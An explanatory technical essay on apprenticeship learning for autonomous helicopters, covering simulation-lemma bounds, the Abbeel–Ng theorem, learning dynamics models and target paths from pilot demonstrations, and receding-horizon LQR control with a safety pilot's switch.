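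Long tasks are a problem because of the $H^2$. For the 35-second hover, with $H = 1{,}750$, an error of 0.001 per step gives a bound of 3,062. The largest possible utility is only about 1,750, so the bound says nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the cause in the way errors add up. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh $\varepsilon$ of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead tracked the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, which shrinks by a factor of at most $1-\varepsilon$ per step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a model with no error in the rewards, this gives

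$$|U_M(\pi) - U_{\hat M}(\pi)| \le H - \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^H}{\varepsilon}$$

For the hover, the new bound is about 924, which is informative but still more than half of the maximum. Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches the bound, so no better one is possible in general. Their example uses two MDPs with the same two states. The first state earns a reward of 1 per step and the second earns nothing. In one MDP, neither state can be left, while in the other, the first state leads to the second with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step.

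If a helicopter has a 0.1 per cent risk of crashing at each step and its model includes no such risk, the model predicts a utility of 1,750 when the true figure is about 826. Over a long flight, a small error in the modelled dynamics can therefore cause the model to miss a likely crash.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers two kinds of dynamics. In both, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loop returns a policy with

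$$U_M(\pi) \ge U_M(\pi_T) - \alpha$$

after a limited number of rounds $N$, provided that $N_T$ and $k_1$ are large enough. The limit on $N$, and the sufficient values of $N_T$ and $k_1$, are all polynomial in $1/\alpha$, $1/\delta$, the horizon, the maximum reward and the size of the system.

For a finite system, size means the number of states and the number of actions. The other kind has continuous states and follows an equation with unknown matrices $F$ and $G$:

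$$x_{t+1} = F\phi(x_t) + G u_t + w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the control input, $\phi$ a known function of the state that may be nonlinear, and $w_t$ normally distributed noise. The learner estimates $F$ and $G$ by regularized linear regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty on large coefficients. The size of such a system is defined by the number of state variables and inputs and the overall magnitude of $F$ and $G$.

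This second case is the one that matters for a helicopter. Dividing each of its twelve state variables into only ten levels would produce $10^{12}$ states, so even a bound polynomial in the number of states would be useless. The bound for the linear case depends instead on the number of state variables. Abbeel and Ng note that an earlier helicopter model in coordinates attached to the aircraft had this linear form. The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some choice of $F$ and $G$ describes the real machine exactly.

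The noise helps in the proof because variational distance does not measure how far apart two states are. Without noise, a prediction wrong by one millimetre would count as completely wrong, with a distance of 1. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the true and predicted distributions overlap, and their distance is at most the prediction error divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is one centimetre, a one-millimetre error gives a distance of no more than 0.04.

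### Why the loop has to end

The argument rests on two facts. First, once the teacher has flown enough trials, the model accurately predicts the teacher's utility in every later round. Second, the learner can visit badly modelled states only a limited number of times, because each visit supplies data that improves the model there.

Suppose the margin is 1 and the teacher's true utility is 8. A policy fails its test if its average utility is more than 0.5 below the teacher's average. Both averages come from enough trials to be within 1/16 of the true values, so a policy that fails has a true utility below 7.625. The model is accurate to within 1/8 for the teacher's policy, so it predicts a utility of at least 7.875 for that policy. The search could have chosen the teacher's policy, and it finds a policy whose predicted utility is within 1/8 of the best, so the chosen policy had a predicted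 utility of at least 7.75. If that policy fails its test, the prediction was more than 1/8 too high.

By the contrapositive of the Simulation Lemma, such an error must come from state-action pairs that the policy reaches and the model predicts poorly. For a ten-step task with a maximum reward of 1, a policy whose predicted utility is off by more than 1/8 has at least a 1 in 160 chance per trial of reaching a pair where the model's error exceeds 1/1,600. Otherwise, the lemma's two terms would add up to no more than 1/8. A test in which the policy falls well short of its predicted utility is therefore likely to produce data where the model is inaccurate. Since there are finitely many pairs, and each needs only a finite amount of data to model accurately, these failures must eventually stop.

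In *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post about the paper, the author asks whether it is wise to compute an approximate policy from an approximate model, since learning theorists usually try to avoid approximating twice. As the example shows, the proof handles this by giving the search and the model separate error allowances of $\alpha/8$, which both fit inside the margin. The proof leaves open whether fitting the model and finding the policy in one step would learn faster.

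The first fact needs care because the learner keeps adding data from its own failed tests. In a finite system, each state-action pair has its own count, and every visit is another independent sample of the same probabilities, whichever policy led there, so more data does no harm. In a linear system, however, all the data are used to estimate the same two matrices, so flights in one region could make predictions less accurate in another.

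Abbeel and Ng handled this by letting an imaginary adversary choose every state and input that the learner meets after the demonstration. They compared the sum of squared prediction errors for the true parameters with the sum for a wrong candidate that predicts the teacher's flights badly. After the demonstration, the true parameters have the smaller sum, by an amount proportional to $N_T$. The adversary can choose where the next data point lies but not its noise, so on average no new point favours the wrong candidate. The probability that noise reverses the gap falls exponentially as the gap grows. They then extended the result from one wrong candidate to all of them at once.

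The second fact also takes a different form in linear systems, which have infinitely many states. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of badly predicted steps in $N$ rounds is at most $c\sqrt N$ for some constant $c$. If the tests keep failing, the number is also at least $bN$ for some constant $b > 0$. Both bounds can hold only while $N \le (c/b)^2$, so the loop must end by then.

### What the teacher has to supply

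Although the learner in this loop never explores, it cannot get stuck far below the teacher's level, because the model already describes one policy that reaches that level. But the learner stops as soon as it comes close enough to the teacher, even if a much better policy exists. Without exploration, the method therefore lacks the guarantee of near-optimal performance that E3 and R-max have.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning (2014)* objects that methods of this type are heavily limited by the quality of the teacher's demonstrations. This is only partly right for the 2005 loop. Abbeel and Ng point out in a footnote that the proof requires an accurate initial model for at least one good policy, which need not be the teacher's. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, and even a set of bad ones would do if they pass through the right states.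 For example, a pilot who keeps swinging back and forth across the hovering point never hovers well, but the recordings may contain enough data near a good hover for a program to work out how to hold one. The stopping rule would then need a higher standard than the pilot's own score.

Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010), in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, removed the need to fix the number of demonstrations in advance. Their teacher watches the learner and may demonstrate the task after a trial in which the learner did worse than the teacher would have. In each trial, either the learner probably reaches a badly modelled state-action pair, it performs about as well as the teacher, or the teacher's demonstration probably passes through such a pair. The first and third outcomes can happen only a limited number of times.

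Finite and linear systems can be learned efficiently without a teacher, so for them a demonstration helps by removing the need for exploration policies. For some other problems, a demonstration makes learning feasible. A lock with $n$ two-position switches has $2^n$ combinations, so a learner could need about a billion attempts to open one with 30 switches, whereas a single demonstration shows the combination.

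Walsh and colleagues also observe that, because the teacher provides the useful experience, the learner can use a model that makes pessimistic predictions where it has little data. R-max has to be optimistic about an untried action, but a learner with a teacher could assume that the action ends in a crash and still reach the teacher's level. The 2005 proof would allow this in a finite system, because the model's predictions for state-action pairs that the teacher almost never visits hardly affect the teacher's predicted utility.

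The loop does not require such pessimism, however, and a linear model has no natural way to express it. Once regression has estimated $F$ and $G$, the equation predicts the result of any input in any state. A model fitted only to data from gentle flight will still give a precise-looking prediction for a full-power dive.

### The bound on demonstrations

For finite systems, Abbeel and Ng give explicit numbers. It is enough if the teacher performs

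$$N_T \ge \frac{4096\,|S|^3|A|\,H^5R_{\max}^3}{\alpha^3}\,\log\frac{256\,H^2R_{\max}|S|^3|A|}{\delta\alpha}$$

trials, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Consider a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions, a horizon of 10, a maximum reward of 1, a margin of 1 and a failure probability of 0.1. The fraction is $8.2\times10^{11}$ and the logarithm about 20, so the teacher has to give about $1.6\times10^{13}$ demonstrations. At fifty decisions a second, ten steps take a fifth of a second, and the demonstrations alone would last about 100,000 years.

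The other two numbers are also impractically large. Each test consists of about 440,000 trials, and the bound on the number of rounds is $7.6\times10^{12}$.

The first number comes mainly from three requirements. The model must be accurate to within 1/1,600, as in the proof. It must be that accurate even for pairs that the teacher reaches in only one trial out of 3,200. To guarantee that accuracy, the paper's formula requires about 1.3 billion visits to each pair. At one visit per 3,200 trials, that takes about $4\times10^{12}$ trials, and safety factors in the proof account for the remaining factor of four.

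This bound is partly loose. With ten possible next states, the average variational distance after $n$ visits is at most about $\tfrac12\sqrt{10/n}$, which falls to 1/1,600 after 6.4 million visits. Lobel and Parr's sharper lemma would help less, reducing the number of visits to about a fifth, because the usual lemma is already fairly tight when the errors are this small.

A later algorithm has much better bounds, but it explores. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, studied a learner that must match an expert without being told the reward function. They measured its regret, the total amount by which it falls short of the expert over all $K$ trials while it is learning. The learner adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and its regret is at most of the order of

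$$\sqrt{H^4|S|^2|A|K} + \sqrt{H^3|S||A|K^2/N_T}$$

Dividing by $K$ gives the average shortfall per trial. The first term then shrinks with more trials, and the second only with more demonstrations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term for the toy problem falls to the margin of 1 after 2 million trials, and the second after 20,000 demonstrations. The same simplification of the 2005 bounds gives $2\times10^{10}$ trials and $2\times10^{8}$ demonstrations, 10,000 times as many of each.

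Shani and colleagues also argue that the 2005 result holds only when demonstrations are abundant, and that a learner with few of them has to explore. They tested this by running their algorithm with and without the exploration bonus in a small simulated MDP, 400 times for each number of demonstrations. The bonus lowered the regret for every number of demonstrations, even when the learner started with a model fitted to the expert's trials. The experiment is good evidence that exploration speeds up learning, but it has little bearing on a helicopter, because in a simulated MDP a learner loses some reward in a bad trial and then starts the next one as usual.

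### Trillions in theory, three in practice

On the real helicopter, Abbeel and colleagues needed at most three iterations of the loop. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives numbers that are sufficient in the worst case but may not be necessary. It does not confirm the theorem, however, because the helicopter learned from minutes of flight, far less data than the theorem requires to guarantee success.

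The difference arises partly because the 2006 helicopter model has fewer unknowns than the toy problem. The toy problem has 20 state-action pairs with ten possible outcomes each, which leaves 180 probabilities to estimate separately. The helicopter model has 18 coefficients, apart from the noise, and every moment of flight provides information about several of them.

The bound on the number of demonstrations is polynomial, so it does not double with every additional state or time step. But it still grows eightfold when the number of states doubles and thirty-twofold when the horizon doubles, even before the logarithm is included. An engineer could not use it to decide how long the pilot should fly. The theorem does give reason to expect that the loop will eventually end, because a failed test is informative, and that adding the test's data to the model is the right response.

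### Few failures, but not safe ones

The theorem limits the number of failed tests but not the damage each one does. In the mathematics, a crash is a trial with a low total reward, and the next trial starts from a fresh initial state. After a real crash, the next trial requires another helicopter.

Abbeel and Ng base their claim that exploitation policies are safer on their experience flying dozens of policies, writing that exploitation policies "tend to be more benign" in practice. There are reasons to think they are often right. An exploitation policy, unlike E3's exploration policy, takes account of a penalty for crashing. The best policy for hovering also tends to stay near the states in the pilot's recordings, where the model is most accurate.

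Nothing in the loop forces the learner to stay in known states, though. The search picks the policy with the highest predicted utility, and that prediction may be high because of an error in the model. Suppose that a thousand candidate policies are equally good and that the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner's score will be about 3.2 points too high. The learner may therefore end up in unknown states without seeking them out, because the model's predictions there are too favourable.

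Some exploitation policies in the helicopter project were unsafe. Abbeel and colleagues found that their first optimised controllers were unstable on the real aircraft because they switched rapidly between low and high control values. The researchers then added a penalty for changing the inputs too quickly. They also used a program to infer the reward function's weights from the pilot's flying. Many of the intermediate weights produced controllers that were unsafe to fly, so the researchers adjusted the weights by hand. A policy that is optimal for its model and reward function can still be dangerous if either is wrong. In this project, people reviewed what the algorithm produced and rejected some of it.

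Even a policy that passes the test may crash. Suppose the teacher earns a reward of 1 at each of 1,750 steps and the designer sets the margin at 5 per cent. The loop then accepts a policy whose average total reward is up to 2.5 per cent below the teacher's. A policy that hovers perfectly in 95 per cent of flights and crashes at a random moment in the rest loses, on average, half the reward in the flights that crash. Its overall average is 2.5 per cent lower, so it passes. A large penalty for crashes can prevent this, but it widens the range of rewards, and the bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the cube of that range. For the same margin, a range a thousand times as wide raises the bound at least a billionfold.

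Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any error. The 2005 theorem, for example, assumes that the machine is reset after each trial. They proved a guarantee without assuming that errors are recoverable, for a learner that can consult a mentor at any time. The learner measures how similar the current state is to states it has met before. If the state is unfamiliar, the learner asks for help, and the mentor shows it what to do before it acts. The proof assumes that what the learner knows about one state also applies to others, but less reliably the less similar they are.

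Over time, both the learner's average shortfall and the rate of its questions fall to zero. The shortfall is how much less reward the learner gets than the mentor would have got from the same starting point, so a learner that wrecks its machine keeps falling further behind a mentor who would still be flying. In the 2005 loop, by contrast, the teacher finishes demonstrating before the learner's first flight, so the learner cannot ask for help when it reaches a state the demonstration did not cover.

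With this protection, the theoretical guarantee on performance improves slowly. The bound on the total shortfall after $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state. With twelve dimensions the exponent is 25/26, so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, times as many steps. The mentor also has to be available throughout. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, says this can be too demanding, and studies a learner that has no mentor but may decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. A helicopter in the air can't decline to act, because it needs constant correction.

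## How a pilot's flights become a controller

The 2005 proof assumes that the learner has a reward function and a way to search for good policies. For the real helicopter, the Stanford team had to build both, along with the dynamics model, and most of the data they used came from the pilot. By 2010, their system learned a rough model from general flying, then used demonstrations of a particular manoeuvre to learn a path to follow and a better model near that path.

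### A model from twenty minutes of flight

The pilot first flew for about twenty minutes, which at 100 records a second gave Abbeel and colleagues some 120,000 pairs of states and inputs. A second radio receiver on the ground picked up the inputs from the pilot's transmitter. The helicopter carried motion sensors and a compass to measure its state, as the 2003 aircraft had. Cameras on the ground tracked its position to within about 25 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres, because a satellite antenna does not always point at the sky during aerobatics. A Kalman filter, which weighs noisy measurements against a prediction of how the state changes, combined the sensor and camera data into one estimate of the state.

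The model predicts accelerations, and a simulator adds these up over time to get velocities and positions. Two of its six equations are

$$a_z = A_z v_z + g_z + C_4 u_4 + D_4 + w_z$$

$$\dot\omega_x = B_x\,\omega_x + C_1 u_1 + D_1 + w_{\omega_x}$$

The first equation gives the helicopter's acceleration along its own vertical axis, which depends on the velocity $v_z$ and the part of gravity $g_z$ along that axis, and on the collective $u_4$. The second gives the angular acceleration in roll, which depends on the roll rate $\omega_x$ and the left-right cyclic $u_1$. The $w$ terms are random noise. The other four equations have a similar form, and the six together have 15 coefficients to estimate from flight data. The 2006 version had three more coefficients, for translational lift and for the collective's effects on pitching and turning.

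In a version for flight with the engine off, $B_x$ was −5.74 per second, and the matching coefficient for forward speed was −0.05. If the constant terms are ignored, these values mean that a roll loses half its speed in about an eighth of a second once the stick is back at neutral, while drag takes fourteen seconds to halve the forward speed.

Velocities measured in coordinates attached to the aircraft can change without any force, and predicting accelerations avoids this problem. If a helicopter flying forwards at 10 metres per second swings its nose 90 degrees to the left but keeps travelling in the same direction, its forward speed falls from 10 to 0 and its sideways speed rises from 0 to 10. Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng, in *Learning vehicular dynamics, with application to modeling helicopters*, note that the industry's standard linear models could not capture this, because the effect depends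 on speed and turning rate together. Their model learns only the physical accelerations. The simulator then uses geometry to convert the velocity into the new coordinates and adds gravity, whose size and direction are known.

Handling gravity separately also reduces the need for dangerous data. The model applies the same equations whether the helicopter is upright or inverted, so upright flights can be used to predict inverted flight. In 2006, Abbeel and colleagues fitted their model for flips and rolls to five minutes of upright flight, because their sensors were less accurate upside down. The model was good enough to fly both manoeuvres, although an upright recording contains no information about how the airflow changes in a flip.

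The simplest way to estimate the coefficients is linear regression on one-step predictions, which takes less than a second of computing. But a controller has to plan further ahead than one step, and small errors accumulate. The paper on vehicle dynamics therefore also tried to minimise the error of whole simulations:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\lVert \hat s_{t+h|t} - s_{t+h}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat s_{t+h|t}$ is the state the model predicts $h$ steps after starting from the true state at time $t$. At ten steps a second and $H = 20$, each simulation lasts two seconds.

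The second prediction starts from the first, which also depends on the coefficients, so this is no longer an ordinary regression. The algorithm simulates with its current coefficients, solves a regression with the simulated states held fixed, moves part of the way towards the solution, and repeats. On test flights of two helicopters, the resulting models were consistently more accurate than those from one-step regression. But they took up to 80 minutes to fit, and by 2010 the team had found that plain regression was often accurate enough for control.

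The model leaves out much of the known physics. It omits the state of the airflow, allows each input to affect only one axis, and makes drag proportional to speed, where most physical models use the square of speed. The team tried adding the coupling between rotations about different axes, but this did not make the simulator more accurate.

### The pilot does the exploring

Regression cannot learn the effect of a stick that never moves. If the pilot holds the collective still, $C_4u_4 + D_4$ is constant, and no amount of data will show how much of it comes from each term. The pilot therefore sweeps the sticks, as for the hovering model, and also makes step inputs, moving a stick abruptly to a new position. Abbeel and colleagues included step inputs because these reduce the flying needed.

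As the Stanford papers state, their algorithm never uses an exploration policy, but this is because a pilot has already done the exploring. The pilot knows roughly which inputs the helicopter can survive and can stop a sweep that starts to go wrong. The same twenty minutes of data can also be used for every later manoeuvre, so the pilot takes this risk only once. Some risk remains, as the project's first crash showed.

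Some control inputs are too dangerous even for an expert. In autorotation, a way of landing without engine power, only the air flowing through the rotor keeps it turning. Large inputs slow the rotor, possibly so much that the pilot loses control of the helicopter, so the pilot made only small, gentle inputs with the engine off. To predict the effect of larger ones, Abbeel and colleagues assumed that each input's effect was proportional to the rotor speed $\Omega$, so that the collective's term became $C_4u_4\Omega$. They could then estimate $C_4$ from vigorous sweeps with the engine running and apply it at the lower rotor speeds of autorotation.

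### From ten imperfect flights to one path

Once the system has a model, it needs a goal. For hovering, the goal is a fixed point, but for aerobatics it is a path that gives the position, orientation and speed at every moment. The team wrote their first paths by hand. Their path for a flip was impossible to fly because it kept the helicopter at one point in space while it turned over.

A recorded flight is physically possible, since a helicopter has already flown it. Replaying the pilot's stick movements would still fail because of gusts and other disturbances, according to the 2008 news release *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly*. A controller could instead follow the recorded path and correct for the wind, but it would also reproduce the pilot's mistakes. Coates, Abbeel and Ng argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations* that a learner with one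 demonstration can at best repeat it, whereas several imperfect demonstrations may go wrong in different ways and so reveal the flight the pilot intended.

The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept the five or so flights that were reasonably good. Averaging these flights moment by moment does not work. If one flip runs slightly behind another, the helicopter may be upside down in one recording while still on its side in the other. The average is then an orientation that neither flight had at that moment, and the averaged path may be impossible to fly.

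Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, treat the intended path as a hidden quantity and each demonstration as a noisy measurement of it:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + \beta_t + \text{noise}$$

$$y^k_j = z_{\tau^k_j} + \delta^k_j + \text{noise}$$

In the first equation, $z_t$ is the intended state and control input at moment $t$, $f$ is the rough model, and $\beta_t$ is a slowly changing correction to it. This equation keeps the intended path close to one the helicopter can fly. In the second, $y^k_j$ is the $j$-th record of demonstration $k$, and $\tau^k_j$ is the moment on the intended path that the record corresponds to. The term $\delta^k_j$ is slow drift in position, which even an expert finds hard to prevent during aerobatics. Without it, the algorithm would have to treat a steady sideways drift as a long run of independent errors that happened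 to point the same way.

The hidden path has twice as many time steps as the average demonstration. From one record to the next, a demonstration may advance by one, two or three of these steps, so the pilot can fly any part of the manoeuvre at 0.5 to 1.5 times the usual pace.

The algorithm has to find the path, the alignment in time and the size of the noise terms, each of which depends on the others. It therefore estimates them in turn:

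1. It begins by spacing the records of each demonstration evenly along the hidden path.
2. With this alignment fixed, a Kalman smoother estimates the path. Unlike a Kalman filter, which has to work during the flight, a smoother can also use measurements from later moments.
3. The algorithm re-estimates the size of each noise term from the differences that remain between the path, the model and the demonstrations.
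4. With the path fixed, dynamic time warping finds the best alignment for each demonstration.
5. The algorithm updates the probabilities of advancing by one, two or three steps, and returns to the second step until the results settle.

The second and third steps are one round of expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and adjusting the settings of the model that contains them. As a simplified example, suppose the dynamics model predicts an altitude of 10 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, while the demonstrations average 12 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The smoother weights each value by one over its variance, here 1 and 4, which gives an estimate of 11.6 metres. If the third step then increases the dynamics model's estimated variance, the next estimate will move closer to the demonstrations.

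Dynamic time warping, which also has uses in speech recognition, avoids checking every alignment. For a demonstration of 1,000 records there are more than $10^{476}$ of them. The method instead fills in a table with

$$Q(j,t) = \ell(y_j \mid z_t) + \max_{t'\in\{t-1,\,t-2,\,t-3\}}\left[\ell(t\mid t') + Q(j-1,t')\right]$$

where $Q(j,t)$ is the score of the best alignment that places record $j$ at moment $t$. The first term measures how well the record fits the path there, and $\ell(t \mid t')$ how likely a step of that length is. Both are logarithms of probabilities. With 2,000 moments on the hidden path, the table has two million entries, and each needs only three comparisons.

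This step treats the current path as exact, so it is not guaranteed to improve the overall fit. Coates and colleagues report that the approximation worked very well in practice.

The team could also give the algorithm advice, as an instructor would give a student. For flips, rolls and tic-tocs, they specified that the helicopter should stay in place by adding an imaginary measurement that put it at a fixed point throughout. They gave this measurement noise too, because a helicopter cannot stay perfectly still during a flip, and the amount of noise set how strictly the algorithm followed the advice. They also specified that loops should lie in a vertical plane. The resulting loops were also rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although the team had not specified that loops should be round.

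The method depends on the pilot making different mistakes in different flights. If the pilot enters every loop too slowly, the algorithm cannot distinguish this habit from what the pilot intended, unless someone adds advice against it. The expert must also use judgement to choose the good demonstrations beforehand.

### Correcting the model along the path

The rough model worked for hovering and other steady flight, but in some aerobatic manoeuvres its prediction of vertical acceleration was wrong by as much as 3g, three times the acceleration of gravity. An error that large puts the predicted vertical speed off by about 3 metres per second after a tenth of a second, so a controller could not use the model to plan those manoeuvres.

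Abbeel and colleagues attribute the model's errors more to its description of the helicopter's state than to its equations. The description omits the airflow and treats the helicopter as completely rigid, although the blades flex. Airflow and flexing are hard to measure, but if the helicopter flies the same path every time, both should be roughly the same whenever it reaches the same point. Its progress along the path can therefore substitute for them. The model's errors also tend to repeat, so the system can predict them, according to Communications of the ACM.

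The demonstrations show these repeated errors clearly only after alignment. In the first forty seconds of one aerobatic routine, the raw recordings suggested vertical errors of roughly 1g to 2g, but the errors came at different times in different flights. Once the algorithm had aligned the recordings, their size and position along the path became clear. The correction $\beta_t$ already includes the average error at each point. To capture how the error changes with the state and the controls, the team then fitted a separate model for each moment $t$, giving a record from moment $t'$ the weight

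$$W(t') = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $\sigma$ between one and two seconds. At $\sigma = 1$, a record from one second away has 37 per cent of the full weight, and one from two seconds away less than 2 per cent.

Each local model is fitted to little data, and the flights vary little within a short stretch of a manoeuvre. For example, if the pilot always raises the collective at the same point as the helicopter pitches, the two effects cannot be separated. The regression therefore penalises departures from the rough model, so that a coefficient changes only if the data supports the change. Weighting by similarity of state as well as by time would have been more accurate, but would have required fitting new models during flight. The controller uses its model about 52,000 times a second, so the team computed every local model in advance.

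### Weights that were unsafe to fly

The controller also needs a reward function that gives the relative importance of different errors. With a target path, the reward is a sum of penalties for squared deviations from it:

$$R_t = -\,e_t^{\top} Q_t\, e_t - u_t^{\top} R_t^{u}\, u_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the difference between the actual and the intended state, $u_t$ is the control input, and the matrices $Q_t$ and $R_t^{u}$ hold the weights. In 2006 the reward had 24 terms, including penalties for rapid input changes and persistent errors. Nobody knew in advance how many metres of position error should count as much as ten degrees of tilt.

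The program used inverse reinforcement learning to infer weights from the pilot's flying. The algorithm picks weights, finds the best controller for them, compares that controller's behaviour with the pilot's, and then picks new weights. The controllers should fly more like the pilot over time, but the early ones were often unsafe to fly. *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control* explains that if a weight is too small, the controller allows large errors and the helicopter may enter states that the model describes badly, while a weight that is too large makes the controller respond to even small errors with violent inputs.

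The team kept the idea but adjusted the weights themselves. After each flight they looked for the term on which the computer differed most from the pilot, then raised or lowered that term's weight. If the computer held its position better than the pilot but used larger inputs, they would raise the penalty on inputs and lower the one on position. For the 2006 flip, Abbeel and colleagues spent about an hour choosing weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated with those weights, which it never did during the pilot's flips. They therefore increased the penalty on changing inputs, which gave them the final controller.

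A flip requires some fast inputs, however, and a penalty on all changes in input would have suppressed them. The team therefore designed the controller in two stages, first planning the best sequence of inputs for a simulated flight without disturbances, then penalising only changes that departed from this plan.

The choice of weights mattered much less once the team began to learn paths from demonstrations. A helicopter following an impossible path always has some error, and the weights determine how that error is divided among the terms. If the path is close to one the helicopter can fly, all the errors can be small at once. A wide range of weights then worked, and scaling the terms to about the same size was often enough. The path now contained most of the information about the pilot's goal, so the system no longer had to recover it from 20 or so weights.

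### Planning two seconds ahead

For a system with linear dynamics and squared penalties, engineers can compute the best controller exactly. The method is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It works backwards from the end of the flight, as an example with a single error $e$ and a single input $u$ shows. Let the error follow $e_{t+1} = a e_t + b u_t$ and let each step cost $q e_t^2 + r u_t^2$. If the best possible cost from the next step onwards is $p_{t+1}e_{t+1}^2$, then the best input now is $u_t = -k_t e_t$, with

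$$k_t = \frac{a b\, p_{t+1}}{r + b^2 p_{t+1}}, \qquad p_t = q + a^2 p_{t+1} - a b\, p_{t+1} k_t$$

For an unstable system with $a = 1.1$ and with $b$, $q$, $r$ and the final $p$ all set to 1, $k$ is 0.55 for the last correction and 0.68 for the one before it, and it settles at about 0.70 for earlier steps. Each step then reduces the error to 40 per cent of its previous size. Raising the input penalty $r$ to 10 makes $k$ settle at only 0.37, which leaves 73 per cent of the error after each step. As $r$ approaches zero, $k$ approaches 1.1, the value that would remove the whole error in one step, however large an input that takes. Such a controller is likely to overcorrect on a helicopter that responds with a delay.

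A helicopter's dynamics are nearly linear close to any given state, though not overall. The program therefore makes a linear approximation of them along the target path, solves the LQR problem, simulates the resulting controller, makes a new approximation along the simulated flight, and repeats. This process can fail if the first simulated flight strays too far from the path. To prevent that, the program starts with an artificially easy model, in which the next state is 99.9 per cent the target state and 0.1 per cent what the real model predicts, and gradually reduces the target state's share to zero.

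All of this happens before take-off and produces a controller for every moment of the manoeuvre, along with an estimate of the future cost from each moment on. But a gust can push the helicopter into a state where the approximations no longer hold, so the system repeats the calculation twenty times a second during flight, starting from the helicopter's current state. Each calculation covers the next two seconds and uses the earlier estimate for the cost of everything after that. Engineers call this receding-horizon control because the end of the plan keeps moving forward.

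The two-second planning horizon was a compromise with the speed of the computer. In simulation, a helicopter that had left the path usually got about 80 per cent of the way back in two seconds, while five seconds would have been enough for a full return. Abbeel and colleagues compared horizons of two seconds, one second and zero in real flights on a calm day, with zero meaning only the controllers computed before take-off. The helicopter finished the routine in every case, but the total penalty was considerably higher with shorter horizons. Replanning mattered more in stronger wind. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far off the path that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back, which the researchers say the precomputed controllers could not have done.

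The program has time for only three or four rounds of approximation in each twentieth of a second. If they do not converge on a solution, the helicopter uses the precomputed controller for that step, and the program starts afresh at the next. The calm-day flights showed that the precomputed controller could fly a whole routine by itself. It differs from the usual fallback policy because it takes over when a calculation fails, not when the next action looks too risky. If the model is wrong, a calculation can still converge on a dangerous plan, and the safety pilot had to watch for this.

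### The safety pilot's switch

The flight computer stayed on the ground and sent its commands through the safety pilot's ordinary hobby transmitter, using a socket on the back that instructors normally use to let a student fly. The transmitter sent the computer's commands only while the pilot held down a switch. When the pilot let go, it went back to sending the positions of the pilot's sticks.

On an earlier helicopter from MIT and the Draper laboratory, the test pilot took control by flipping a switch, according to MIT. On the Stanford helicopter, the computer flew only while the pilot held a switch, so a startled pilot could take over just by letting go. The pilot still had to recognise the problem in time and fly the helicopter out of whatever attitude the computer had left it in. If the sticks were far from the computer's last command, the controls would also jump at handover.

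The switch also affected the data. The receiver on the ground recorded whatever the transmitter sent, so it could not record the pilot's stick positions while the computer was flying. The team added an offset to one channel of the computer's signal, too small to affect the flight. The computer used this offset to identify its own commands and determine at each moment whether it or the pilot was in control.

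### A tic-toc from demonstration to flight

In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and pitches quickly back and forth in place, like the pendulum of an upside-down clock. The team first wrote flight paths by hand. These were good enough for novice-level flips and rolls, but every attempt at a tic-toc with one failed. Pitch angle, thrust, and horizontal and vertical motion all affect one another, so a path that looks sensible may be impossible to fly.

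According to Stanford University's project page, the computer first flew flips in November 2006. It flew flips based on a single demonstration in June 2007, and both flips and tic-tocs based on several demonstrations in September 2007. The pilot, Garett Oku, flew the tic-toc repeatedly while the system recorded the helicopter's state and the control inputs. These flights also provided data on tail-down flight, so the computer's first attempt at it did not have to rely on a model fitted only to other kinds of flying.

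The algorithm then aligned the demonstrations, removed the drift in position and applied the advice to stay in place. The timing of each swing in the inferred path was now known, so the algorithm could fit the local models to how the helicopter had responded at that moment. The program computed its controllers and cost estimates from the path and these models. The safety pilot held down the switch, and the computer flew the tic-toc successfully on its first attempt.

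The team then added data from the computer's own flight to the model and computed a new controller, which took only seconds. Relearning the path would have taken several minutes, so they kept the old one between flights. A tank of fuel lasted about eight minutes, long enough to test several successive controllers.

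## What the helicopters did in flight

Learned controllers were hovering real helicopters at least six years before the 2007 tic-toc. Bagnell and Schneider published an early one in 2001, in *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*. Many dynamics models fit a short flight recording about equally well, and a controller tuned to one of them may fail if another is more accurate. Bagnell and Schneider therefore searched for a controller that did well on average across a distribution of plausible models. It achieved a sustained hover, although Ng and colleagues note that it controlled only the cyclic inputs.

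### From hovering to competition manoeuvres

The 2003 controller of Ng and colleagues operated all four of the helicopter's inputs, and they built its simulator from less than six minutes of a pilot's flying. They searched for a policy with PEGASUS, a method that Ng and Jordan had published in 2000 and that Bagnell and Schneider had also used. A simulator generates gusts from random numbers, so the same policy gets a different score each time, and a search can keep a policy that was merely lucky. PEGASUS draws the random numbers once and reuses them, so every policy is tested in the same gusts. When Ng and colleagues drew new numbers for each evaluation, the search never found a reasonable controller.

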